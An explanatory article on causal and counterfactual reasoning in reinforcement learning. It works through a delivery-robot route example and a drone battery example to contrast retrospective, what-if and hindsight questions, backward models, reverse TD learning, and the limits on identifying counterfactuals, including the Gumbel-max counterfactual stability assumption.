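# Causal Explanation and Counterfactual Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning Agents

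## The questions an agent can ask about its past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and ends up in a new situation. Most of what it learns is about what its actions will lead to. Researchers have also built agents that reason about what led to the present situation, what caused an outcome, and what would have happened after a different choice. These questions are easy to confuse in everyday English, but they need different information to answer, and more experience does not always help. The most precise terms for distinguishing them come from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data and assumptions.

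### A delivery robot with two routes

A robot leaves a depot every morning with a parcel for a customer. It can take a short route through the town centre or a long one around it. The parcel arrives on time with probability 0.8 by the short route and 0.6 by the long one.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here "at the depot with a parcel". The *action* is the choice of route. The *reward* is a number that the robot's designer assigns to events, here 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. In this example, the robot chooses at random each morning, taking the short route with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.1, so that it keeps learning about both. An *episode* is one run from depot to doorstep. The *return* is the sum of rewards from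 some moment on, with later rewards usually weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The robot receives a single reward at the end of each episode, so without discounting the return is 1 or 0.

A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from each state under its policy. The depot's value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. Agents often keep a separate value for each action, usually written Q. Here Q is 0.8 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one.

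The robot does not start out with these numbers. It has to estimate them, and a common way to do so uses the *temporal-difference error*, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define as

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S),

where S is the state the agent has just left, S′ the state it has entered, R the reward it received on the way and V the current estimate of value. The error is the gap between what the agent expected before the step and what it can expect after it. On a late morning the reward is 0 and nothing more is to come, so the error is 0 − 0.78 = −0.78. Now put a checkpoint halfway, and suppose that the robot reaches it with only a 0.3 chance of still being on time. The error is then −0.48 at the checkpoint and another −0.3 at the customer's door. So the errors locate the moments at which the prospects worsened. They don't reveal why, or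 whether the other route would have gone better.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. With a good world model, the robot can test a route without driving it. The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function.

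### Four kinds of question

This morning the robot took the short route and arrived late.

A *retrospective question* is about what has probably happened, given where the agent is now. Suppose the route log is missing and the dispatcher knows only that the parcel was late. The robot takes the short route and is late on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of mornings. It takes the long route and is late on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. The chance that it came by the short route is therefore 18/22, or about 0.82. The short route is more punctual, but it accounts for most late deliveries because the robot uses it far more often. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, argue that a model of a physical system should trace how the system reached its current state as well as predict what comes next. Some researchers train backward models for this purpose, which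 predict what probably came before a given state.

A *what-if question* is about what an action would lead to, answered without using any knowledge of how things turned out. For example, the answer to "What if the robot takes the long route?" is that it arrives on time with probability 0.6. The answer to "What if it had taken the long route?" is the same, as long as we don't use the fact that the robot was late.

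A *hindsight counterfactual* takes the observed outcome into account. Given that the robot arrived late by the short route, would it have arrived on time by the long route on the same morning, with the same traffic and the same red lights? The Physical Intelligence Team stresses that everything except the decision must stay the same. In their example, a model replays a robot hand's grasp from another direction. The object may move differently as a result, but if its mass or friction also changes, the comparison no longer isolates the decision.

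An agent can also ask *what caused this?* Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points to the test used in civil courts, where a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. Applying this test to the robot's choice of route requires the hindsight answer for the long route. Fuller definitions of an actual cause, meaning the event that brought about this outcome on this occasion, also require comparing what happened with what would have happened.

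### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts such questions into three levels.

| Level | Pearl's example | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? | The parcel was late. Which route did the robot probably take? |
| Intervention (doing) | Will aspirin cure my headache? | If the robot takes the long route, will it be on time? |
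| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The robot was late by the short route. Would the long one have been on time? |

Each level has its own notation. An association is a conditional probability, P(y | x), the chance of y among cases where x occurred. An intervention is P(y | do(x)), the chance of y when someone sets X to x from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. A counterfactual is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the chance that y would have occurred had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′.

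Association and intervention can differ enough to reverse a decision. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, where a patient's age affects both the prescription and the recovery. Age is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome. It is rescaled to a number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. Treatment A cures patients with U below 0.4. Treatment B cures fewer, say those with U below 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, because everyone who received it was too old for it to work, while a quarter of the patients on B do. Yet A would cure 40% of all patients and B only 20%. If the records leave out age, an agent that learns from them will pick the worse treatment.

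Pearl's central claim is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. Passive records alone, in any quantity, do not settle what an intervention would do. Experiments alone do not settle a hindsight question either, since nobody can rerun a drug trial to see how the same patients would have fared without the drug. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) makes the reason precise with the example of patients who went untreated and died. The probability that they would have recovered with treatment involves two versions of the world at once, one in which they went untreated and one in which they were treated, while an interventional probability involves only one.

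### Structural causal models

To join the two versions, one needs a model that can hold a morning's luck fixed while the action changes. A *structural causal model* does this. It is a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each equation as

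Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for its noise. The functions themselves are deterministic. All the chance sits in the noise, and once the noise is fixed, so is everything else. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone.

Any MDP can take this form. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) defines the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise term for the environment, and gives the policy separate noise for its random choices. This adds information to the standard description of an MDP by transition probabilities and rewards, which, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, captures the distributions at only one of Pearl's levels. An ordinary world model has the same limit. From enough mornings it can learn the figures 0.8 and 0.6, but these don't determine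 whether a morning that is bad for the short route tends to be bad for the long one too.

In one structural causal model for the robot, each morning has a random number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. U represents road conditions everywhere, from clear at low values to bad at high values. The short route is on time when U is below 0.8, and the long route when U is below 0.6, which reproduces both probabilities. The model also implies that when U = 0.7, the short route is on time and the long route is late.

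Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps, and for the late morning they go as follows.

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise from what happened. The robot took the short route and was late, so U was at least 0.8. Before the trip U could have been anything from 0 to 1; now it lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.
2. *Action*: replace the choice of route with "long", and leave the rest of the model and the inferred range of U as they are.
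3. *Prediction*: run the edited model. The long route is on time only when U is below 0.6, and no value between 0.8 and 1 qualifies. The probability is 0.

So the what-if answer for the long route is 0.6, and the hindsight answer is 0. The 0.6 applies to mornings in general, most of which had better roads than this one.

The same three steps cover the other things that might have happened:

| What happened | What it implies about U | Chance that the other route would have been on time |
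|---|---|---|
| Short route, late | 0.8 or more | 0 |
| Short route, on time | below 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |
| Long route, late | 0.6 or more | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Long route, on time | below 0.6 | 1 |

Averaging the hindsight answers for the long route gives the what-if answer. The short route is on time on 80% of mornings, when the hindsight answer is 0.75, and late on 20%, when it is 0, so the average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. These values depend on the single shared U, however, and another noise mechanism with the same 0.8 and 0.6 can give different hindsight answers.

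### What an agent's own experience can answer

Although the clinic's records were badly misleading, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that a reinforcement learning agent usually does not need a causal model. When an agent learns online, meaning from its own actions, ordinary conditional probabilities give correct answers to what-if questions. For example, if the robot was on time on 60% of the mornings it took the long route, it can treat 0.6 as the effect of choosing that route.

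The argument is that an agent learning online faces no confounders, because it has access to everything that went into its own choices. A confounder would have to influence both the action and the outcome without the learner seeing it. Random exploration doesn't introduce one either, because the coin flip that sends the robot down the long route doesn't affect the traffic.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a player in a game like hockey or soccer. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and these shots go in only if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability one half. Half of the player's shots therefore score, and the player, who knows whether they are injured, can rely on that figure. A coach who cannot see injuries observes the same rate. But if the coach orders everyone close to the goal to shoot, half of them will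 be injured and miss, so only a quarter of the shots will score. A coach who expects half to score makes the same mistake as the agent with the clinic's records.

The example also clears up an ambiguity in Pearl's levels. "What if I had shot instead of passing?" mentions the action actually taken, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places such questions on the counterfactual level even when they don't mention the outcome. This is correct for the coach, who can infer that a player who was close to the goal and didn't shoot must be injured, so the chance of a goal had that player shot is 0 rather than a quarter. The player learns nothing new from the pass, so the answer for the player is the ordinary conditional probability. Schulte and Poupart therefore split Pearl's top level in two, with what-if questions below hindsight questions, and prove that an agent learning online can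 use conditional probabilities to answer what-if questions and all questions on lower levels.

One objection is that agents may not know what causes their choices. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler in a casino whose drunkenness influences the choice of bet. They reply that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program. This seems right for the robot, since its route comes from a known policy and a random number. The reply does not apply to an agent that learns from somebody else's decisions, as in the clinic.

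Even online, hindsight questions can require more than the probability of an outcome given what the agent observed and did at the time. Suppose the player is healthy and close to the goal but doesn't shoot, and a moment later the team scores. The goal shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in. Without that evidence, the estimated probability of scoring from the earlier shot was one half. Conditioning on what the player could see at the time and the decision to shoot can't raise it to 1, because the evidence came later and through a different action. The robot has the same problem, since each morning in its log includes only one route, short or long.

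Schölkopf and colleagues note that the action values Q are closer to interventions than to counterfactuals, which is why agents can estimate them from data. Practitioners sometimes call these values counterfactuals because they cover actions that the agent did not take. Schölkopf and colleagues place interventional and counterfactual questions at the two ends of a continuum, where a question comes closer to a full counterfactual as the evidence reveals more about the noise. The question about the late robot lies in between, because the robot's lateness narrows U to the top fifth of its range without fixing its value.

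### Learning from one bad morning

The what-if answers are enough for choosing tomorrow's route. If U is drawn independently each morning, the 0.8 route is still better than the 0.6 route, even if the agent was late today. But a learning agent doesn't know these numbers and has to estimate them from outcomes that depend on both its choice and luck.

Suppose the robot's estimates are correct, and after each trip it moves the estimate for the route it took a tenth of the way towards the outcome. One late arrival lowers the short route from 0.8 to 0.72. Two more in a row lower it to about 0.58, below the long route's 0.6, and the robot now prefers the worse route. The roads haven't changed; three late arrivals in a row on the short route have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 125. A world model used in the ordinary way can make the short route look even worse. When it simulates the long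 route on one of those mornings, it samples new traffic and produces an on-time arrival six times in ten, so taking the short route looks like a bad mistake.

In the shared-U model, the long route would also have been late on each late morning, so the choice made no difference and the outcome was bad luck. On each on-time morning, the long route would have been on time with probability 0.75, so choosing the short route raised the chance of arriving on time by 0.25. The average over all mornings is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2, which is the short route's true advantage. Using the same draw of luck for both routes leaves this average unchanged but reduces the variance of the difference in outcome from 0.40 per morning, with separate draws, to 0.16. The robot therefore needs about two fifths as many mornings for the same precision.

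Kim and colleagues argue for building hindsight into learning because randomness in the environment can swamp the effect of an action, even when the agent has an accurate world model. They argue that comparing the observed episode with an altered version of it helps to separate the action's effect from the randomness.

Hindsight can also inform the next decision if the hidden circumstance outlasts the episode. In Schulte and Poupart's game, the goalkeeper's condition does not change from one moment to the next. A player who infers from a teammate's goal that the goalkeeper is unfit learns something about the shot they did not take and has good reason to take the next one.

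## What a model that runs backward in time can answer

The dispatcher who works out that a late parcel probably came by the short route is using a one-step *backward model*, which infers the previous state and action from the outcome. Its output depends on which actions the agent usually takes as well as on how the world works.

### Turning a forward model around

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and lands in state s′. How often this happens depends on three things: the share of its time that the agent spends in s, written d(s); the probability π(a | s) that its policy picks a there; and the forward probability P(s′ | s, a) that the environment then produces s′. Their product is the share of all steps that take this particular form. Dividing by d(s′), the share of steps that end in s′ by any path, gives the backward model:

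B(s, a | s′) = d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) / d(s′).

This is Bayes' rule. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) uses it to define backward models for planning. The paper assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under its policy and has been running long enough for the shares d to settle. Applying the one-step model n times gives the probable states n steps earlier. For the late parcel, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.22 = 0.82, as before.

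Only P describes the environment. The policy enters directly through π and indirectly through d, because it determines where the agent spends its time. If the robot took each route on half of its mornings, it would be late by the short route on 10% of all mornings and by the long route on 20%. The chance that a late parcel came by the short route would fall from 0.82 to 0.33, with no change to the roads. A forward model learned under the old policy would still be correct, but the backward model would have to be relearned.

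One might hope to remove this dependence by telling the model which action the agent took. Forward models work that way: given the state and the action, the policy no longer matters. Chelu and colleagues show that the trick fails in reverse. The backward model for a known action is

B(s | s′, a) = [π(a | s) / B(a | s′)] × [d(s) / d(s′)] × P(s′ | s, a),

where B(a | s′) is the probability that a was the last action, given the present state. The policy is still there, in both ratios.

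For example, suppose a north corridor and a south corridor meet at a door, and going forward from either one always leads to the door. The robot is at the door and its last action was "forward". It could have come from either corridor. If its policy takes it through the north corridor three times as often as the south, the probability that it came from the north is 0.75. If it uses both equally, the probability is 0.5.

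Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) encounter the same difficulty in *AI in a vat*, which studies world models as test environments for AI agents. An operator of such an environment may want to trace a bad outcome back to its origins. The model has no fixed policy, because the agent under test supplies the actions. They prove that such a model can run backward one step at a time if and only if the next state and the action in between contain everything that the agent's actions reveal about the previous state. The corridors fail this condition because an earlier action, "turn north", reveals the corridor. The condition always holds when the action and the next state together determine the previous state, or when the model takes no actions as input.

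That last case explains why the formula for B includes the policy. Once a policy is fixed, the agent's choices become part of the system's own randomness, so the system is a process without outside input and can always be reversed. When no policy is fixed and the condition fails, an operator can still work out a belief about an earlier state from the full record of later actions and outcomes.

### Values that look back

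A full distribution over possible pasts is often unnecessary. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) describes how to learn a single number about the past instead, such as how much fuel a car has probably used by the time it reaches a certain town.

The main example is a microdrone that moves around a ring of four locations, L1 to L4, with a charger at L4. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and a counterclockwise move uses 1%. One move in a hundred fails, which leaves the drone where it was and uses no battery. L1 is the next location clockwise from L4, so a drone at L1 is one counterclockwise move from the charger. Suppose the drone moves clockwise with probability 0.1 and counterclockwise with probability 0.9.

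The predictive question is how much battery a drone at L1 will use before its next charge. This is an ordinary value function in which energy takes the place of reward. Write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the expected use from each location, in per cent. Failed moves drop out, since they cost nothing and change nothing:

- v₁ = 0.1 × (2 + v₂) + 0.9 × (1 + 0)
- v₂ = 0.1 × (2 + v₃) + 0.9 × (1 + v₁)
- v₃ = 0.1 × (2 + 0) + 0.9 × (1 + v₂)

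The zeros stand for arrival at the charger. The solution is v₁ ≈ 1.4, v₂ ≈ 2.7 and v₃ ≈ 3.5.

The retrospective question is how much battery a drone found at L1 has already used since its last charge. Here the equations need the backward model. The drone spends a quarter of its time at each location, so the shares d cancel. Failed moves aside, it came to L1 from L4 by a clockwise move with probability 0.1, or from L2 by a counterclockwise move with probability 0.9. With w for the expected past use:

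- w₁ = 0.1 × (2 + 0) + 0.9 × (1 + w₂)
- w₂ = 0.1 × (2 + w₁) + 0.9 × (1 + w₃)
- w₃ = 0.1 × (2 + w₂) + 0.9 × (1 + 0)

Now the zeros stand for departure from the charger, and the solution is w₁ ≈ 3.5, w₂ ≈ 2.7 and w₃ ≈ 1.4. A drone at L1 has used about 3.5% and will use about 1.4% more. The drone usually flies the circuit L4, L3, L2, L1 and back, so at L1 it has typically made three moves and has one left.

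If it chose its direction by flipping a fair coin, both figures would be 4.5%. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) describes the same contrast in models of animal behaviour, where processes whose transitions tend to run both ways look similar in reverse, while those with directed cycles look quite different.

Zhang and colleagues define the quantity behind w as the *reverse return*,

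Ḡₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) Ḡₜ₋₁, with Ḡ₀ = 0,

where Rₜ is the reward for the step that ended at time t, and the discount γ can differ from state to state. Setting γ to 0 at the charger and 1 elsewhere wipes the running total each time the drone leaves L4. The expected reverse return in each state, W, satisfies a reverse Bellman equation, of which the three equations for w are instances:

W(s′) = Σ B(s, a | s′) [r(s, a) + γ(s) W(s)],

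with the sum over all predecessor states s and actions a, and r(s, a) for the expected reward. Strictly, W is a long-run answer. A drone that starts at L4 and is at L1 one step later has used exactly 2%. As time passes the starting point matters less and less, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the expectation converges when the process keeps returning to every state.

An ordinary value function can't easily replace the backward model here, because the drone may recharge along the way. Suppose each episode starts at L4 and ends at L1, and the value function adds up the energy used. On the path L4, L3, L4, L1, the drone recharges when it returns to L4, so the reward for that return would have to cancel all the energy used so far, which depends on the path. Adding the battery level to the state would fix this but make the state space much larger. It would also tie the transitions to one definition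 of reward, so the same data could no longer be used to answer other questions.

### Learning the answers from experience

The agent doesn't have to know B to learn W. *Reverse TD*, Zhang and colleagues' basic algorithm, makes this update after every step, with a small step size α:

W(Sₜ) ← W(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) W(Sₜ₋₁) − W(Sₜ)].

Reverse TD updates the estimate for the state the agent has just entered, using the estimate for the state it left. The ordinary temporal-difference rule works in the opposite direction. Predecessor states occur in the right proportions in the agent's experience. A variant mixes in the actual running total Ḡ, and when it relies on that total alone, it becomes plain regression, predicting battery used from location. On the drone, versions that relied less on the running total did best because the total varies widely from one visit to the next.

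The proportions are right only if the data come from an agent following the policy that the question is about. Suppose they come from a drone that flies at random. Half of its arrivals at L1 are clockwise moves from L4, but under the policy of interest only one in ten would be. The learner can correct for this by weighting each move by its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the random policy, which gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for clockwise moves and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for counterclockwise ones.

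This action ratio is enough for one-step learning about the future, because an estimate for a state depends only on what follows it, not on how often the state appears in the data. Learning about the past needs a second correction. In the corridor example, the robot always goes forward to the door, whatever its policy did earlier, so the action ratio is 1 and corrects nothing. If the data contain equal numbers of arrivals from north and south, but the robot would come from the north three times in four under the policy of interest, the learner has to weight northern arrivals by 1.5 and southern ones by 0.5. These weights are the *density ratio*, the share of time the agent spends in a state under the policy of interest divided by that state's share of the data. The drone doesn't need this correction, because it spends a quarter of its time at each location under both policies. In general,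 the agent must estimate the density ratio, and Zhang and colleagues' proof of convergence holds only when the ratio is exact.

An expectation is also a poor basis for an alarm. If a drone at L1 has used 6% instead of the expected 3.5%, whether something is wrong depends on how much the figure normally varies. Zhang and colleagues therefore also learn the whole distribution of the reverse return in each state, approximated by 20 quantiles.

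### What reverse values were good for

Zhang and colleagues' first application is fault detection on a device with very little memory. A drone that flies alone for weeks can't store its full log, but it can keep one number, the battery used since the last charge, and update it at each step. Whoever finds the drone compares that number with the learned distribution for its location. The score is the probability that a normal drone's number would differ from the observed one by more than one percentage point.

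They learned the distributions from random flight, then let the drone fly 10,000 normal steps under the 0.1 policy and 10,000 faulty ones. In one fault, the navigation failed and the drone flew clockwise with probability 0.9. In the other, the engine used an extra 2% on half of the steps. The score rose in both cases. The navigation fault is easier to detect in some of the places where the drone might be found than in others. It moves the expected figure only from 3.5% to 2.4% at L1, but from 1.4% to 6.1% at L3. A high reading at L3 fits either fault, so the alarm indicates that the past was unusual but not in what way.

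On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the scores also rose after a fault, but false alarms were more likely because rewards there vary widely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple heuristics outperform their method in the domains they tested, and they present it as a proof of concept.

The other test used retrospective answers only indirectly, as an extra training task for IMPALA, an established deep reinforcement learning agent. The agent learned reverse values for questions that a second network generated, to try to improve its internal representation of the game. With this task, it beat plain IMPALA in seven of ten Atari games, by more than 25% in five of them. It also beat an agent with an extra task of predicting immediate rewards in all ten, but it beat an agent whose extra questions were about the future in only three. Learning about the past therefore helped in most games, but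 usually no more than learning about the future. Each result averages only three training runs.

### Credit for paths not taken this time

Other researchers use backward averages inside the learning rule. Many agents keep an *eligibility trace*, a fading memory of the states visited in the current episode, so that a surprising reward updates all of them at once. In *Expected Eligibility Traces*, van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that picks up a key and opens a door to an unexpected reward. A trace gives credit to picking up that key, but not to picking up a spare key that would have opened the same door. Their algorithm replaces the trace with its average over all the ways the agent has reached the present state, so a surprise also updates states that often precede the present one but didn't in this episode.

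If the state captures everything relevant to the future, the expected trace provably leaves the average update unchanged and never increases its variance. The benefit is largest where many paths merge. In one test, the agent entered one of up to 128 parallel chains at random, all of which led to the same final state, where the reward was usually +1 and occasionally −1. As the number of chains increased, the error grew quickly with the ordinary method and more slowly with the expected trace. Expected traces also sped up learning on the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

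Van Hasselt and colleagues call this counterfactual credit assignment, but the quantity they average reflects what has tended to precede this state under the agent's policy. The method doesn't hold an episode's random events fixed and change the action. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it more plainly as a model-free alternative to backward planning.

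An agent may already have most of this information. The *successor representation* is a table M whose entry M(i, j) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state j, starting from i. Each row looks ahead from one state. Bailey and Mattar (2022), in *Predecessor Features*, show that each column looks back:

M(i, j) = [d(j) / d(i)] × Z(j, i),

where Z(j, i) is the expected trace of state i when the agent is in j. The factor in front is the inverse of the ratio of visiting frequencies in the backward model, because M runs from the earlier state to the later one. They tested the idea on Plinko, a game in which a ball bounces down a 6 × 6 board, and their method reached the true values sooner than ordinary traces at every setting they tried. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) proves the general relation: the expected trace is the successor representation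 of the time-reversed process.

In *From Past to Future*, Gupta, Jordan and colleagues (2023) combine the two directions. They train one network to estimate the forward value, the backward value (the discounted reward collected on the way to a state) and their sum, with the parts of the network constraining each other. On a chain of nine states whose rewards jumped between −5 and +5, all three versions of their method estimated the forward values more accurately than ordinary traces did with the same amount of experience, averaged over 100 runs. This is a small problem with a fixed policy, and they leave learning from another policy's data and learning to act better to future work.

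Some recent uses have less to do with learning values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a reverse world model to show users how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to prefer another action. To judge whether a step can be reversed, *Learning to Undo* (2025) measures how often one of two states comes after the other in the agent's own trajectories. It treats a share near 1 as a sign that the step is irreversible and a share near one half as a sign that it is reversible. This measure also depends on the agent's policy, so a robot that never chooses to go back into a room gets the same score as one that finds the door locked behind it.

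### What usually came before, and what produced it

Zhang and colleagues say that retrospective questions emphasise the influence of past events on the present, and Rosas and colleagues write about tracking the causes of undesirable outcomes. But both groups compute the probability of past events given the present, which is association on Pearl's scale.

Suppose a timer opens a door half the time, whatever a robot does. The robot can flash its lamp, which has no effect, or press a button, which always opens the door. Its policy is to flash the lamp 99% of the time and press the button 1% of the time, so the door opens in 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 50.5% of cases. Given an open door, the backward model assigns a probability of 0.495/0.505, or 98%, to the lamp flash and 2% to the button press. The lamp flash therefore precedes nearly every open door, even though only the button press affects whether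 the door opens.

More data will not change these figures, because they are correct answers to the retrospective question. An agent that knows its own policy can get closer to the effect of each action by dividing each figure by how often it takes that action. This gives 0.98/0.99, or about 1, for the lamp and 0.02/0.01, or about 2, for the button, which matches the fact that the door is twice as likely to open after the button as after the lamp. But these ratios are only the forward probabilities that went into Bayes' rule, scaled by a constant. They reliably reflect the actions' effects only when nothing unseen influences both the action and the outcome, and they can't be computed for actions that the policy never takes.

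A backward model also can't settle what caused an event on a particular occasion. Suppose the robot pressed the button and the door opened. The model can show that the button press came first, but not whether the timer would have opened the door anyway, because it describes only what occurred.

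## When data cannot settle what would have happened

The hindsight answer for the late robot was 0, meaning it would have been late on the long route as well. That answer came from a model in which a single number, U, determined conditions on both routes, so any morning bad enough to delay the short route also delayed the long one. The robot's log is no better evidence for this model than for others with the same success rates.

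### One unknown number

If delays on the two routes are unrelated, a late arrival by the short route gives no information about the long one, and the hindsight answer is 0.6, the same as the what-if answer. Suppose instead that drivers who avoid one road crowd onto the other. The short route is on time when U is below 0.8, as before, but the long route is on time when U is at least 0.4, which is still 60% of mornings. A late arrival by the short route means that U is at least 0.8, so the long route would certainly have been on time and the hindsight answer is 1.

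The robot can't tell these mechanisms apart by experiment, because it drives only one route each morning. Let q be the share of mornings on which the short route would be late and the long route on time. The two success rates, 0.8 and 0.6, then fix the other three shares:

| | Long route on time | Long route late |
|---|---|---|
| Short route on time | 0.6 − q | 0.2 + q |
| Short route late | q | 0.2 − q |

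No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.2. The hindsight answer for a late morning on the short route is q/0.2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The shared U makes q equal to 0, separate draws make it 0.12 and the opposed U makes it 0.2. The same q settles all four hindsight questions about the other route:

| What happened | Shared U | Separate draws | Opposed U | All possible mechanisms |
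|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, late | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Short route, on time | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Long route, late | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Long route, on time | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 |

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it. Here the what-if answers are identifiable but the hindsight answers are not. Every mechanism gives the same averages, so an agent can learn unbiased action values from any of them, but the judgement of a single late morning ranges from "bad luck" to "certainly the wrong choice" depending on the mechanism. The data constrain these judgements least for rare outcomes. The short route is on time so often that both routes must be on time on some mornings, but on the few mornings when the short route is late, the long route could be on time every time or never.

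Sending two robots out on the same morning would show whether delays coincide, to the extent that both robots face the same conditions. The same test cannot be run on a patient, because there is no second, identical patient to compare.

The problem extends to Markov decision processes in general. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states. The action taken leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. We can turn either list into an equation with a noise term by laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, drawing U at random, and choosing the state whose segment contains it. If the agent reached state 2, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the segments in numerical order, the alternative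 action would then certainly have led to state 3. With state 4 placed before state 3, it would certainly have led to state 4, even though both orders reproduce every transition probability. The construction works for any transition with finitely many outcomes, and the ambiguity disappears only where the results of actions are certain.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates the two parts of such a model. The interventional part, here 0.8 and 0.6, is typically testable. The other part, here q, describes how the outcomes of different actions are related, and it is a choice that no data can refute. The paper's method lets an analyst change this choice without changing the interventional part.

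### Choosing a mechanism by a principle

One response is to adopt a general rule for choosing among the mechanisms. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*. Suppose that outcome i occurred, and write p for the probabilities under the action taken and p′ for those under the alternative. The outcome under the alternative cannot be some other outcome j if

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ.

The outcome can change only to one whose probability the new action multiplies by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the observed outcome. For the late robot, switching to the long route multiplies the probability of being late by 0.4/0.2 = 2 and the probability of being on time by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Since 0.75 is smaller than 2, the rule excludes an on-time arrival, so the hindsight answer and q are both 0.

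Oberst and Sontag also provide a model that satisfies the rule, called the *Gumbel-max model*. Each possible next state j gets a score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the state's probability and gⱼ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The state with the highest score occurs, which makes the probability of each state j equal to pⱼ. To answer a hindsight question, one samples sets of random numbers, keeps only the sets that reproduce the observed outcome, and recomputes the scores with the alternative action's probabilities. The robot's late arrival implies that g for "late" exceeded g for "on time" by more than log(0.8/0.2) = log 4. On the long route, "late" needs a lead of only log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, so the robot would still have been late.

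With two actions and two outcomes, stability implies *monotonicity*, an assumption with a longer history in epidemiology. It excludes cases in which the action that is better on average does worse than the other. The short route is better on average, so monotonicity excludes mornings on which only the long route is on time. Researchers often have a good reason for the assumption, for example that a treatment can't harm anyone. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats experiments and assumptions as options with costs, and its candidates include a probability of the same kind as q. The paper notes that no trial can measure this probability and that setting it to 0 is exactly the monotonicity assumption, so the cost it assigns to this candidate is the cost of assuming monotonicity.

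If snow causes most of the robot's delays, there is probably good reason to assume stability, since snow that blocks the main roads will also slow the ring road. If the short route is late mainly when a market fills the town centre, stability is wrong, because the long route would have been fine on many market days. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test the assumption and defend it as matching causal intuition. In their four-state example, the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the observed state 2 as likely as before, so stability rules out state 3 as the counterfactual outcome.

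The rule also depends on how the designer describes the states, even when the roads are the same. Suppose the robot's final state records its battery level, which is always lower after the long route. "Late by the short route" and "late by the long route" are then different states, so stability no longer excludes anything, and the Gumbel-max answer for the late morning rises from 0 to 0.6.

With more than two outcomes, stability may not single out an answer. In the four-state example, it leaves states 2 and 4 as possible outcomes, and stable mechanisms for these two actions can give state 2 any probability from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives it 0.77 because of the particular random numbers it uses. Some of the model's answers also look odd. In an example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025), an agent could have moved to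 state 0, 1 or 2 and moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would have reached state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. After taking account of the observation, the Gumbel-max model raises the 0.6 to 0.65, although state 2 was possible in the real episode and did not occur.

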